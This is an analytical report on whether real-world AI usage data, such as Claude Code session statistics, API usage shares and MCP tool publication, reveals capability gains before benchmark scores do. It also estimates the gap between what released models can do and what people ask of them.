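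Success rates can also rise because the users are more skilled. In February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about three points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about four after also accounting for the model, country and type of use. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who had less success may have stopped using it. Either could raise the success rate without any improvement in the model.

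### What changed in Claude Code

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people is the best evidence so far that usage reflects progress, because it tracks both the kind of task and the outcome over seven months. Across the whole period, people used 25% of sessions to build something new and 26% to fix something broken. The share spent on fixing fell during those months, while the shares for operating software, writing and data analysis grew.

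The estimated freelance price of a task also rose, by 27% for the average session. The rise was about 43% for building something, 34% for operating software, and 32% for fixing something.

Over the same months that task value rose, success rates also rose, both for people in software occupations and for everyone else. If users had only become more cautious, success rates would have risen but task value would have fallen, and the reverse would have happened if they had only become more ambitious. Because both rose, the models, Claude Code or its users probably got better.

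The data can't separate these three very well. A better version of Claude Code, running the same model, could produce the same pattern. A higher freelance price doesn't always mean a task is harder for a model, since people charge a lot for long but routine jobs. Anthropic considers its price estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

Expertise accounts for some of the difference in success between sessions. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, regardless of profession. An accountant who has never programmed but can specify exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. Anthropic then compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month and subject.

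| User's rated expertise | Verified success | At least partial success | Verified success after trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% | 4% |
| Intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% | up to 15% |

When a session ran into trouble (errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user), novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Because of this gap, a change in the mix of users could affect the trend. If novices fell from 20% to 10% of sessions, and everyone else had a verified success rate of 30%, the overall rate would rise 1.5 points even if the model didn't improve. Occupation made less difference, with verified success in about 30% of sessions for people in software jobs and about 26% for people in other jobs.

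### Who makes the decisions

Delegation may increase as models become more capable, since people should hand more over to a model they trust. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session and assign each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. These averages combine all seven months, so they don't show whether people delegated more as the models improved.

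The amount of work Claude does per prompt is another measure. On average, Claude took about ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

Actions and output per prompt also varied with the user. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, against five actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of this difference seems to come from the tasks and models that experts and novices used. With those and other factors held constant, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that is about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output, compared with raw ratios of 2.4 and 5.3.

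A rise in actions per prompt could therefore come from better models, more expert users, a change in the work, or less efficient agents that need more steps. Johnston and colleagues' token counts for OpenAI's Codex have the same weakness, because an agent can use many tokens on an easy task.

Whether delegation rises or falls is also an unreliable sign of capability. In November 2025, Anthropic found that people in countries with higher Claude use per person left less of the decision-making to Claude. Together with the lower directive share among experienced users, this suggests that people who know a model well sometimes prefer to work closely with it. An increase in delegation within a domain is weak evidence of progress there without evidence that the work succeeded.

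### Time saved

Researchers can also divide the estimated time a task would take without AI by the time a person spent working on it with AI. If a task would have taken an hour and takes ten minutes, the time savings factor is six. METR estimated factors between about 1.5 and 13 for seven of its staff in January 2026, and treats them as soft upper limits on the real productivity gain. Committed code explained about 46% of the day-to-day variation in one person's estimated task time.

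One reason is that AI help changes what people choose to do. METR examined eight pieces of work by one person and found that about 47% of the estimated time went to work they would not have done without AI. Another is that the transcripts leave out the rest of the job. Someone who spends four hours on coding, sped up by a factor of four, and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a factor of only 2.5. The person with the highest factor also ran more than two agents at once on average, so a rise in time saved may come from organising agents better.

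Comparing models is more useful for tracking capability. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that early results from METR's pilot study of Claude Code data suggested newer models saved users significantly more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic gave no figures for either result, and METR was still completing its analysis.

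Comparing models within a few weeks of each other removes much of the effect of seasons and changing users. Selection effects remain, because the first people to switch to a new model may be more skilled and may give it their hardest problems. The speedup factor can also fall while people save more time. Suppose someone finishes a one-hour task in ten minutes with an old model, then a four-hour task in an hour with a new one. The factor drops from six to four, but the time saved rises from 50 minutes to three hours.

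A randomised trial can avoid this by assigning which tasks people do with AI, but people still choose whether to enter the trial. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. For the second, which began that August, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefited most were probably the most likely to stay away, which would make AI look less helpful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once.

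### Model choice and user feedback

People's choice of model also shows where they think ability matters. In February 2026, Opus cost more per token on the API than Anthropic's other models, and people on Claude.ai had to switch to it from the default, Sonnet. Anthropic found that people on Claude.ai used Opus for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 on the API for every extra $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task. API customers pay for each token and can set a model for each workflow, so they have more reason to choose carefully.

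Opus's share of each type of work shows which work people consider worth a better model, but progress could move that share in either direction. Lawyers might switch to a new Opus that could draft reliable contracts, then switch back to Sonnet when a new version could do the same. A fall in Opus's share of legal work could therefore mean that a cheaper model had improved enough to do the work, or that Anthropic had tightened its usage limits. One would need each model's success rate on legal tasks to tell which.

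Microsoft's study of Copilot conversations combined data on the work activity, a model's judgment of whether the AI completed the task, and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Users know what they wanted, so their ratings provide a check on the model's judgment. Anthropic's success rates lack this check. A rise in both completion and positive ratings for the same activity would be better evidence of progress than a rise in either alone.

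Ratings can mislead because only some users leave them, and those users may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Users can also rate a wrong answer highly because it sounds convincing, and as models improve, users may stop giving high ratings to work that would have impressed them a year earlier. Microsoft's study would have to be repeated with the same classifier to show whether any activity was improving.

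### Progress in a single domain

Task difficulty and success, measured together within one domain, are the most promising of these signals. If legal tasks became longer or more valuable while their success rate held steady or rose, better models would be a reasonable explanation, provided the judge and the mix of users had not changed much. The strongest evidence would come from comparing two models on legal tasks of similar difficulty in the same weeks. Time saved could help show that models had improved, but delegation and model choice are too ambiguous to establish it.

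The gap in success rates between novices and experts may also help track capability. Anthropic suggests that if expertise came to matter less for success, models might be starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. In tax work, a narrowing gap would suggest that Claude had begun to ask the questions an accountant would ask, unless novices had started bringing easier returns. Some errors in judging success would affect both groups and partly cancel out in the comparison.

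Success is much harder to confirm outside software. A legal memo has no close equivalent to passing tests or committed code, and an error in it might come to light months later in court. Anthropic's January report gives high success rates for interpreting diagnostic images, one of the main tasks of radiologists. Some of those conversations could have come from patients asking about their own scans, and Claude judged the outcome without knowing the eventual diagnosis. A rise in that rate would be worth investigating but would not show that Claude was getting better at radiology. The most trustworthy success measure therefore covers software, which already has the most benchmarks.

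Success rates are also noisy in small domains. A domain that makes up 0.1% of a million-conversation sample has 1,000 conversations. If two-thirds of them succeed, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a change would have to be at least about four points to stand out from random variation. Splitting the conversations evenly into four bands of task length, to hold difficulty roughly constant, raises that threshold to about eight points in each band. At Anthropic's minimum of 15 conversations for an O\*NET task, a single success rate has a standard error of about 12 points, so even a large improvement could go unnoticed.

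## Does usage move before benchmarks do?

No study appears to have shown that usage generally changes before benchmark scores do. In domains where both changes can be dated, the scores usually changed first or the dates are too rough to tell. Usage is most likely to change first in kinds of work that no benchmark covers well, where it can show that people find a model useful before anyone has measured how well it does the work.

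### Comparing the dates

To test whether usage leads benchmarks, one compares the date u when usage in a domain starts to grow faster with the date b when benchmark scores in that domain start to rise faster. Usage led by b − u days, and a negative number means it lagged.

The published samples make it hard to date the start of a rise in usage. Office and administrative work grew from 10% of Anthropic's API records in August 2025 to 13% in the sample of 13 to 20 November, and the growth could have started at any time in between. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so usage led the new model by four weeks if it began to rise on 1 September, but lagged by nearly five if it began to rise on 1 November. Two samples can settle the order only if no important model came out between them, and developers now release models too often for that.

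There are also too few episodes. Six editions of the Economic Index give at most five changes per domain, and perhaps one or two of those are large enough to call a break. If usage were equally likely to lead or lag, it would lead in all five of five independent episodes about 3% of the time, and in at least four of them about 19% of the time. The episodes aren't independent, since one new model can shift several domains at once.

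Looking for leads after the fact makes this worse. O\*NET has 23 job families, so checking five changes in each means checking 115 changes, and about six would look unusual at the 5% level even if nothing had happened. Whoever runs the test should name the domain and the expected direction beforehand.

Researchers can run a new benchmark on old models that are still available, and so date an ability to the first model that had it. A developer can reconstruct past usage only from conversations it has kept. This gives benchmarks an advantage in establishing which measure moved first, since even a benchmark invented years later can help. For an early warning, however, all that matters is which measure the public could see move first.

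Usage data does badly on the second test because it takes time to publish. Anthropic released its figures for 13 to 20 November 2025 on 15 January 2026, eight weeks after the sample ended. By then the figures described an earlier generation of models, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, four days after it stopped sampling. The new model's benchmark scores had been public for over seven weeks. The delay varies considerably between studies. Anthropic's study of scientists came out five weeks after the last session, while the outside groups' studies of conversations from April and May 2026 came out on 26 August. A one-month lead over benchmarks would still be of historical interest, but nobody could have acted on it with an eight-week publication delay.

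### Scores come out on release day

The main argument against usage moving before benchmarks is that developers usually publish a model's scores in the same announcement that releases it to the public. Before then, only the company and a few early testers can use the model. If an existing benchmark covers a new ability, public usage can therefore rise no earlier than the score appears, even if people adopt the model immediately. When a model stays unreleased, as with some of 2026's advances in mathematics and hacking, there is no public usage to compare.

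The argument is weaker for tests that outsiders run. METR publishes a model's time horizon some time after release, if at all, so users may form a view of the model first. But the developer's own scores would still come before users' views.

Usage could come first in other situations. There may be no benchmark for the work, or the benchmark may test something other than what people need. The benchmark may also be saturated, meaning that scores are so near the top that further progress hardly registers. Finally, a released model may have an ability that few people use until a new product makes it convenient. Usage then rises while scores stay the same, because the model hasn't changed. That rise isn't an early sign of improving capability, although it could be how most people first hear of the ability.

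Studies of demand around model releases are consistent with the argument, but they can't test it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used OpenRouter data from January to April 2025 to examine how demand for existing models changed when a new one appeared. It used an interrupted time series, which estimates what would have happened without the release from the earlier trend and attributes any departure from that trend to the new model. The paper describes the shifts in demand after releases as large. It also states two assumptions that may fail. The first is that nothing else of similar importance happened at the same time, such as a large app starting to use OpenRouter, and the second is that the release itself didn't draw people to OpenRouter or away from it.

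This design measures changes in usage from release day. If demand for coding had begun to climb a month earlier, the climb would count as part of the baseline, so the method would remove the early movement that a forecaster hopes to find.

It also measures demand for models, which is different from demand for a kind of work. The paper's subtitle distinguishes substitution, where a new model takes use from older ones, from market expansion, where it adds new use. Suppose a new coding model attracts 100 billion tokens a week, 80 billion of which programmers previously sent to its rivals. Coding use has grown by only 20 billion tokens a week, so the new model's traffic would make that growth look five times as large as it is.

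Models can gain usage while losing share. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examines two releases by Chinese developers, DeepSeek's R1 and the later Kimi K3. It estimates from OpenRouter data that weekly usage of closed models from the top US laboratories grew nearly 39-fold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens. These models still lost share because open models and others grew faster.

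New features show up more clearly in usage data, at least in the first weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an "extended thinking" mode that users could turn on for difficult questions. Anthropic found soon afterwards that people used it for almost 10% of tasks associated with computer and information research scientists, about 8% of those associated with software developers, around 7% for multimedia artists and 6% for video game designers. Developers usually advertise this kind of mode with scores in mathematics and code, which would not have predicted its popularity in creative work. Still, people switched it on because they thought their question was hard, and the figures don't show whether the answers improved.

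### Coding

Coding has the best records of both usage and benchmark scores. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems that users reported in open-source software on GitHub. The table below shows the scores Anthropic reported when it launched each model on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people have checked. The last column gives computing tasks as a share of Claude.ai usage in the next sample Anthropic published.

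| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | METR time horizon | Next Claude.ai sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Oct 2024 | 49% | – | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 62% | – | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 73% | – | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | 77% | about 2 hours | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 81% | about 5 hours | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 81% | 12 hours | about 30% |

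In early 2025, the benchmark score moved before usage did, as the release-day argument predicts. The score rose by 13 points in February, and computing's share of chat rose by three points in March. After that, scores kept rising while computing's share of chat drifted down, partly because programmers were moving to agents and the API. On OpenRouter, programming's share rose steeply in the same year, but the tagging was consistent only from May, so nobody can date the start of that rise well enough to compare it with a release.

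The longer history also suggests that benchmarks move first. Researchers were using SWE-bench to test agents on real repositories in 2024. OpenAI first released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025, and Johnston and colleagues found that its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic likewise reports that the share of GitHub projects using coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Anyone following the scores would have had at least a year's notice of this growth.

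Adoption was even slower among people who program as part of another job. When Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, 81% had tried chatbots but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

One Codex usage measure looks closer to a time horizon. The share of individual users who submitted at least one request for a task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours has risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. METR's horizon for the newest Claude model passed eight hours in February, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the two records roughly match on when such tasks became feasible. However, they cover different companies' models, and the Codex figure has another explanation.

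A user who makes more requests has more chances to make a long one. If each request has a probability p of being for a long task, the chance of at least one in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, someone who makes ten requests has a 1.0% chance of making at least one such request, and someone who makes a hundred has a 9.5% chance. Heavier use could therefore account for almost all of a tenfold rise in the share of users who make such requests, even if the kinds of tasks people bring stayed the same. The share of requests would be a better measure than the share of users.

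The last two rows of the table show how usage data might reveal progress that a saturated benchmark misses. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the SWE-bench score stayed at 81% while the time horizon more than doubled. Claude Code sessions over that winter were moving away from repairs and towards more valuable tasks, which would have been a useful hint of the improvement. But Anthropic published the study in June, and by then METR had already measured the gain.

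METR then ran short of hard tasks, as it warned in May 2026, and had no results from a harder suite until November. For those six months, records of very long tasks in real use could have been the best evidence available, but the published records were too coarse. A count of requests above eight hours does not show whether a model can manage only ten-hour tasks or a full week's work.

In coding, usage has mostly moved after benchmarks. In one case it did not follow, as developers with Fable 5 merged no more work than before even though the model scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro.

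### Office and freelance work

In late 2025, the evidence on office work seemed to conflict. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of them. A month later, Anthropic's API sample showed firms automating more of their office work.

These can both be true because the projects require a model to complete every step, while an API record may contain only one. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability r, and one failure spoils the result. The project then succeeds with probability r²⁰, so a 2.5% success rate implies that r is about 83%. A model at that level would rarely complete a freelance project on its own, but it may still be quite useful to an office that checks its drafts.

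The model is too simple, because real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but it suggests how usage could rise before an end-to-end benchmark does. Firms would start handing over single steps when r was fairly low, while the benchmark would stay near zero until r was high. By November 2026 the best score had reached 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the example, r would only have to rise from 83% to about 96% to reach that score.

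Of these domains, this is the most plausible case of usage moving before benchmarks, but the lead is over one unusually demanding benchmark. GDPval, which tests single pieces of professional work, came out in September 2025, and the best model already matched or beat the human expert in nearly half of comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both results were public before Anthropic's figures on office work appeared in January, so someone who had read them would already have expected more automation in offices.

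Sales and trading are harder to judge. Automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026, a period that began with the release of Opus 4.5. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grade finished work, not whether a cold email wins a customer or a trade makes money. So usage may have given the first public sign that firms considered the models good enough to try. It doesn't show that the models did these tasks well, especially in trading, where people have long paid for software that loses money.

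Nobody can yet say whether usage changed before the big rise in the Remote Labor Index. The two scores are 13 months apart, so they don't show when the rise happened. The same table puts Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at only about 21%, so much of the rise may have come with a single model. As for the usage data, Anthropic dates the latest update of its public index to 26 June 2026. If usage changed first, the spring data would have to show people handing complete projects to AI more often. Anthropic's labels for what each conversation produced could have shown this, but only one edition included them.

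### Science

The share of use devoted to science fell on both Claude.ai and the API between August and November 2025. Anthropic released a stronger model in those months, and there is no reason to think Claude became worse at science. Someone who treated usage share as an indicator of capability would have wrongly concluded that progress had stalled or reversed.

A year later, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), by Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues, examined scientists' use in much more detail. It analysed 207,049 research sessions on consumer plans from 2 August to 30 September 2026, with 128,914 from chat and Cowork and 78,135 from Claude Code. According to a Korean summary, Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), one classifier decided whether a session was research, and another assigned it to a task in SciNet, a database of 7,262 scientific tasks in 34 fields.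 SciNet also estimates how much time researchers spend on each task.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of sessions, chat and Cowork | Share of sessions, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Dividing each task's share of chat use by its share of researchers' time is a better measure than the raw share of use, because it accounts for how much of each kind of work there is to do. Writing's share of chat use is twice its share of researchers' time, while the share for gathering data is less than half its share of their time.

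The researchers then had a language model rate how well AI could in theory do each task. Tasks in the top fifth of these ratings had about twice the share of chat and Cowork usage that they had of research time, and about four times the share of Claude Code usage. People hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical work. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, rather than where they see the hardest problems.

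This is good evidence for the usefulness claim, that high use goes with high ability. It is weak evidence about timing, because all the data come from the same two months. If anything, the phrase "already performs well" suggests that ability came first. A benchmark score would also have been more convincing than a model's rating, because that model may have been trained on a lot of text about researchers using AI for data analysis and writing, in which case its ratings partly reflect use.

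Classification errors are a smaller worry for this result. On 5,000 synthetic transcripts, the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, or 64% once the researchers excluded transcripts that still contained the wording of the task's label. Random errors of this size would usually weaken a correlation, not create one. Park reports that keeping only the sessions the classifier was confident about changed the main correlations by no more than 0.04. Dating a change in one narrow task would be much riskier, because about three in ten task assignments are wrong.

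In a survey of 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, ideas and hypotheses ranked first for their importance to results, yet they took up few sessions. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's suggested reasons include that scientists may prefer to develop ideas themselves, may think AI is limited there, or may discuss ideas in sessions that the classifier put under another task. Only the second reason is about what the model can do, so low use is weak evidence that Claude is bad at coming up with ideas.

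OpenAI's data suggest that it is easy to underestimate how much of this work there is. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, but scientists also often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate, and asked it to refine or evaluate their own questions. They followed up on about a third of its answers for clarification, checking or revision. A fall in that share among requests needing the same expertise might be a better sign of progress than any change in the mix of activities.

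*AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), combined 15 million Gemini interactions with a survey of over 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. When one stage of a job becomes much faster, work piles up at the next. A backlog can therefore be another sign of which stage has sped up, and it doesn't depend on usage shares. It doesn't show that the hypotheses are any better, because scientists might simply have more of them.

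Claude Science could be an example of a product that makes better use of existing abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduced it on 30 June 2026 as an app with over 60 ready-made skills and connections to scientific tools. Ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of its sessions, nearly twice the share in ordinary Claude. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), 73.3% of Claude Science sessions in biology and biomedicine showed a high degree of AI autonomy, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude.

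The 50-point gap is between two products that were available in the same weeks, though it would be a remarkable jump between two models. The connections to databases and computing tools probably explain part of it. The people who installed a specialised workbench may also have had larger jobs in mind. If Anthropic had mixed these sessions into its ordinary series, they would have looked like a sudden advance in AI's ability in biology.

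The science data could support a proper timing test if Anthropic repeated the study. Let ΔU(d,t) be the change in use of task d during period t, relative to the time researchers spend on it, and ΔA(d,t) the change in its measured ability. One could estimate

ΔU(d,t) = a + b₁ΔA(d,t−1) + b₂ΔA(d,t) + b₃ΔA(d,t+1) + error

A positive b₁ would mean that use rises after ability does, while a positive b₃ would mean that use rises first, which is the forecasting claim. Thousands of tasks would help make up for the small number of periods, although a single model release would still move many tasks together. Ability would have to be measured with actual tests, since a language model's ratings could shift just because the model had been exposed to text about the new uses.

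### Where benchmarks are missing

The case for usage is stronger where benchmarks are scarce. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to occupations in O\*NET. It compared the number of examples in each domain with employment and with how much of the work people do on a computer.

Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital, but it has only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3%, or about 58 of the 19,179 examples. The researchers attribute this imbalance to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and whose results are easy to check. A language model matched the examples to types of work, and two human annotators agreed with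 it about 90% of the time on a sample of 90 examples.

The gap in law is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the study included only tests where a model acts in an interactive environment. *JobBench* (2026) mentions PRBench, which has expert-written rubrics for legal and financial reasoning. *JobBench* also criticises GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for choosing work mainly by its economic value. People may be more eager to hand over tedious tasks than valuable ones, so usage could grow in work that neither benchmark contains.

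How much work benchmarks miss depends on how finely one divides the economy. Wang and colleagues found that GDPval covered 48% of their categories of work, the most of any benchmark they examined. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) divides work into 55 industries and finds that GDPval covers 16 of them (29%) and the Remote Labor Index 14. It introduces an automatically scored benchmark that covers all 55, with tasks from real projects by more than 300 practitioners. As such benchmarks become common, there will be fewer domains where usage could move first.

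Unfortunately, usage is thin in many of the same places. Anthropic noted in January 2026 that use had become slightly more concentrated in the most common tasks, mainly coding, even as models became capable of a wider range. The overlap probably exists because developers can train a model most easily on tasks whose results a computer can check, and those tasks are also easy to build benchmarks for and produce output that users trust sooner. According to Park, Anthropic's science study also found that a task's suitability for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) helps explain how well AI does it.

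So usage data is richest where benchmarks are already good. In law or management, it could still give a first hint if there is enough use to pass the privacy thresholds. Evaluators would then need to build a test to check it.

### Tools that developers build for agents

If use follows ability, the building of tools for AI agents might give earlier notice of advances than usage data does. An agent can act only through tools, such as a program that lets it read a calendar or send an email, and somebody has to build these before ordinary users can benefit. Many developers publish their tools openly using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software, so outsiders can track them without asking an AI company for data.

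*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 of these tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The most direct evidence of a lead comes from calendar tools. A developer published an unofficial one for Google Calendar on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own to Claude.ai about four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August, about eight months after the developer's. Managing a calendar through a built-in connection could not have appeared in either company's consumer data before those dates.

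Stein also sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or making a payment, rose from 27% of use to 65% over the 16 months. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. This shift was larger and steadier than most in the conversation data, and it suggests that developers increasingly expected models to act without doing damage. Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions, and used them in a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities.

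But the calendar tool is only one successful example. To know how well tools predict later use, we would also have to count the tools that few people went on to use. Publishing a tool takes little effort, and AI is making it easier. The share of new MCP servers (the programs that contain the tools) made with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A surge in tools for a domain may therefore reflect better coding agents more than any change in the domain itself.

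Downloads are harder to inflate in this way, so Stein used them to estimate use. They were available for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, about a quarter of the total. But a download doesn't show that an agent called the tool or that the call succeeded. Downloads were also concentrated in software-related tools, which made up 67% of those published but 90% of estimated use.

Published tools are probably most useful for showing which actions people will soon be able to delegate. Like usage, they depend on what models can already do, because few developers would maintain a payment tool for an agent that sent money to the wrong account. They could appear several months before mass adoption, as happened with the calendar, and still come after the benchmark score that led someone to build them.

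## How much can released models do that people do not ask of them?

An unused capability is something a released model can do but people do not ask of it. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" and OpenAI uses "capability overhang". Managing a calendar was largely an unused capability until Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their apps in 2025.

Because of this gap, usage data gives only a lower bound on what a public model can do. If Claude drafts a sound lease for one lawyer, it can draft leases of that kind, however few people ask for them. The data contain no evidence either way if nobody asks for a lease. Only successful uses count toward the bound, because people also ask for things that models do badly. And if the lawyer corrected two drafts first, the final lease shows what the lawyer and the model can do together.

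The size of the gap between what models can do and what people ask of them also affects when new kinds of work appear in usage data. They would appear only when models improved if people already used nearly everything that models could do, but if people leave a lot unused, new uses can keep spreading for years without any improvement.

### The longest Claude Code turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn is the time Claude Code works before it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the change came from a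 very small number of turns.

The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped at each launch if the models' ability were the only cause. Steady growth suggests that heavy users were also trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious work, while the product itself improved. Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

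The smoothness is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which spreads a sudden jump over a week, and users don't all switch to a new model on its first day. A jump could also have appeared at only a few launches, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the very start of the period and Opus 4.5 in the middle.

Approval settings are more direct evidence of trust. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for problems.

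Even this comparison does not separate trust from ability. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These were unusually heavy users, and newer models were available by their later sessions.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from holidays swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks. The growth in users could have a large effect on a measure as extreme as the 99.9th percentile. If new users contributed as many turns as established users but none of the very long ones, the 99.9th percentile for all users would equal the 99.8th for established users, and the longest turns would look shorter although nobody had changed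 their habits. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out, which would suggest that better models do lengthen the longest turns.

More trust from users would not lengthen every turn, because Claude often stops by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 12% were to request missing passwords or access, which it would need however much the user trusted it.

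### Why 42 minutes and five hours don't compare

Anthropic contrasts its figure for the longest turns, which had fallen to about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. METR's figure is the time a skilled person would need for the task, while Anthropic's is the time Claude spent working, so the sevenfold difference is not necessarily a gap between what the model can do and what people let it do. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn completes about five hours of human work, and the longest turns already match METR's estimate.

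Anthropic acknowledges the difference in units and says it does not try to reason across the two measures. It still takes the two together as evidence that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may well be true, but the comparison can't establish it without an estimate of how fast Claude works.

METR's figure also refers to tasks on which the model succeeds half the time, in tests where failure has no consequences. Someone working on a real codebase might sensibly choose much shorter tasks, on which the model succeeds nine times in ten. Some of the apparent overhang therefore reflects users' reasonable caution about failure.

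Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released new models during those months, and better models could explain both changes. This would be stronger evidence of an overhang if staff had given the same model more freedom and it had succeeded just as often.

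### Heavy users and ordinary users

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary people use them. To estimate this gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. It compared ChatGPT Plus subscribers with one another so that everyone in the comparison had access to the same reasoning models.

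The typical power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Power users used almost three times as many per message, which implies that they also sent about two and a half times as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user. Among monthly active users of the paid Enterprise version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

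heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that reasoning tokens don't show productivity, and that the 19% may have jobs in which they need no data analysis. It also points out that OpenAI would be the main beneficiary of heavier use.

The objection about need is serious because some people would use far more reasoning than the median even if everyone used exactly as much as their work required. To show that capability is going unused, OpenAI would need evidence that typical users have tasks on which more reasoning would help. It cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits these features would use them more and gain more from them, so the survey doesn't show that others would benefit equally.

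OpenAI calls the comparison an imperfect proxy because it doesn't measure the limit of what the tools can do. Tokens are also a poor unit for the comparison. If a new model needed half as many tokens to solve the same problems, people could give it harder work while their measured use of reasoning fell.

### Leading firms and typical firms

The gaps between businesses, measured the same way, are larger and growing faster. According to OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, firms at the 95th percentile of use generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many in April 2025. Sending more messages explained only 36% of this gap, and the rest came from generating more tokens per message.

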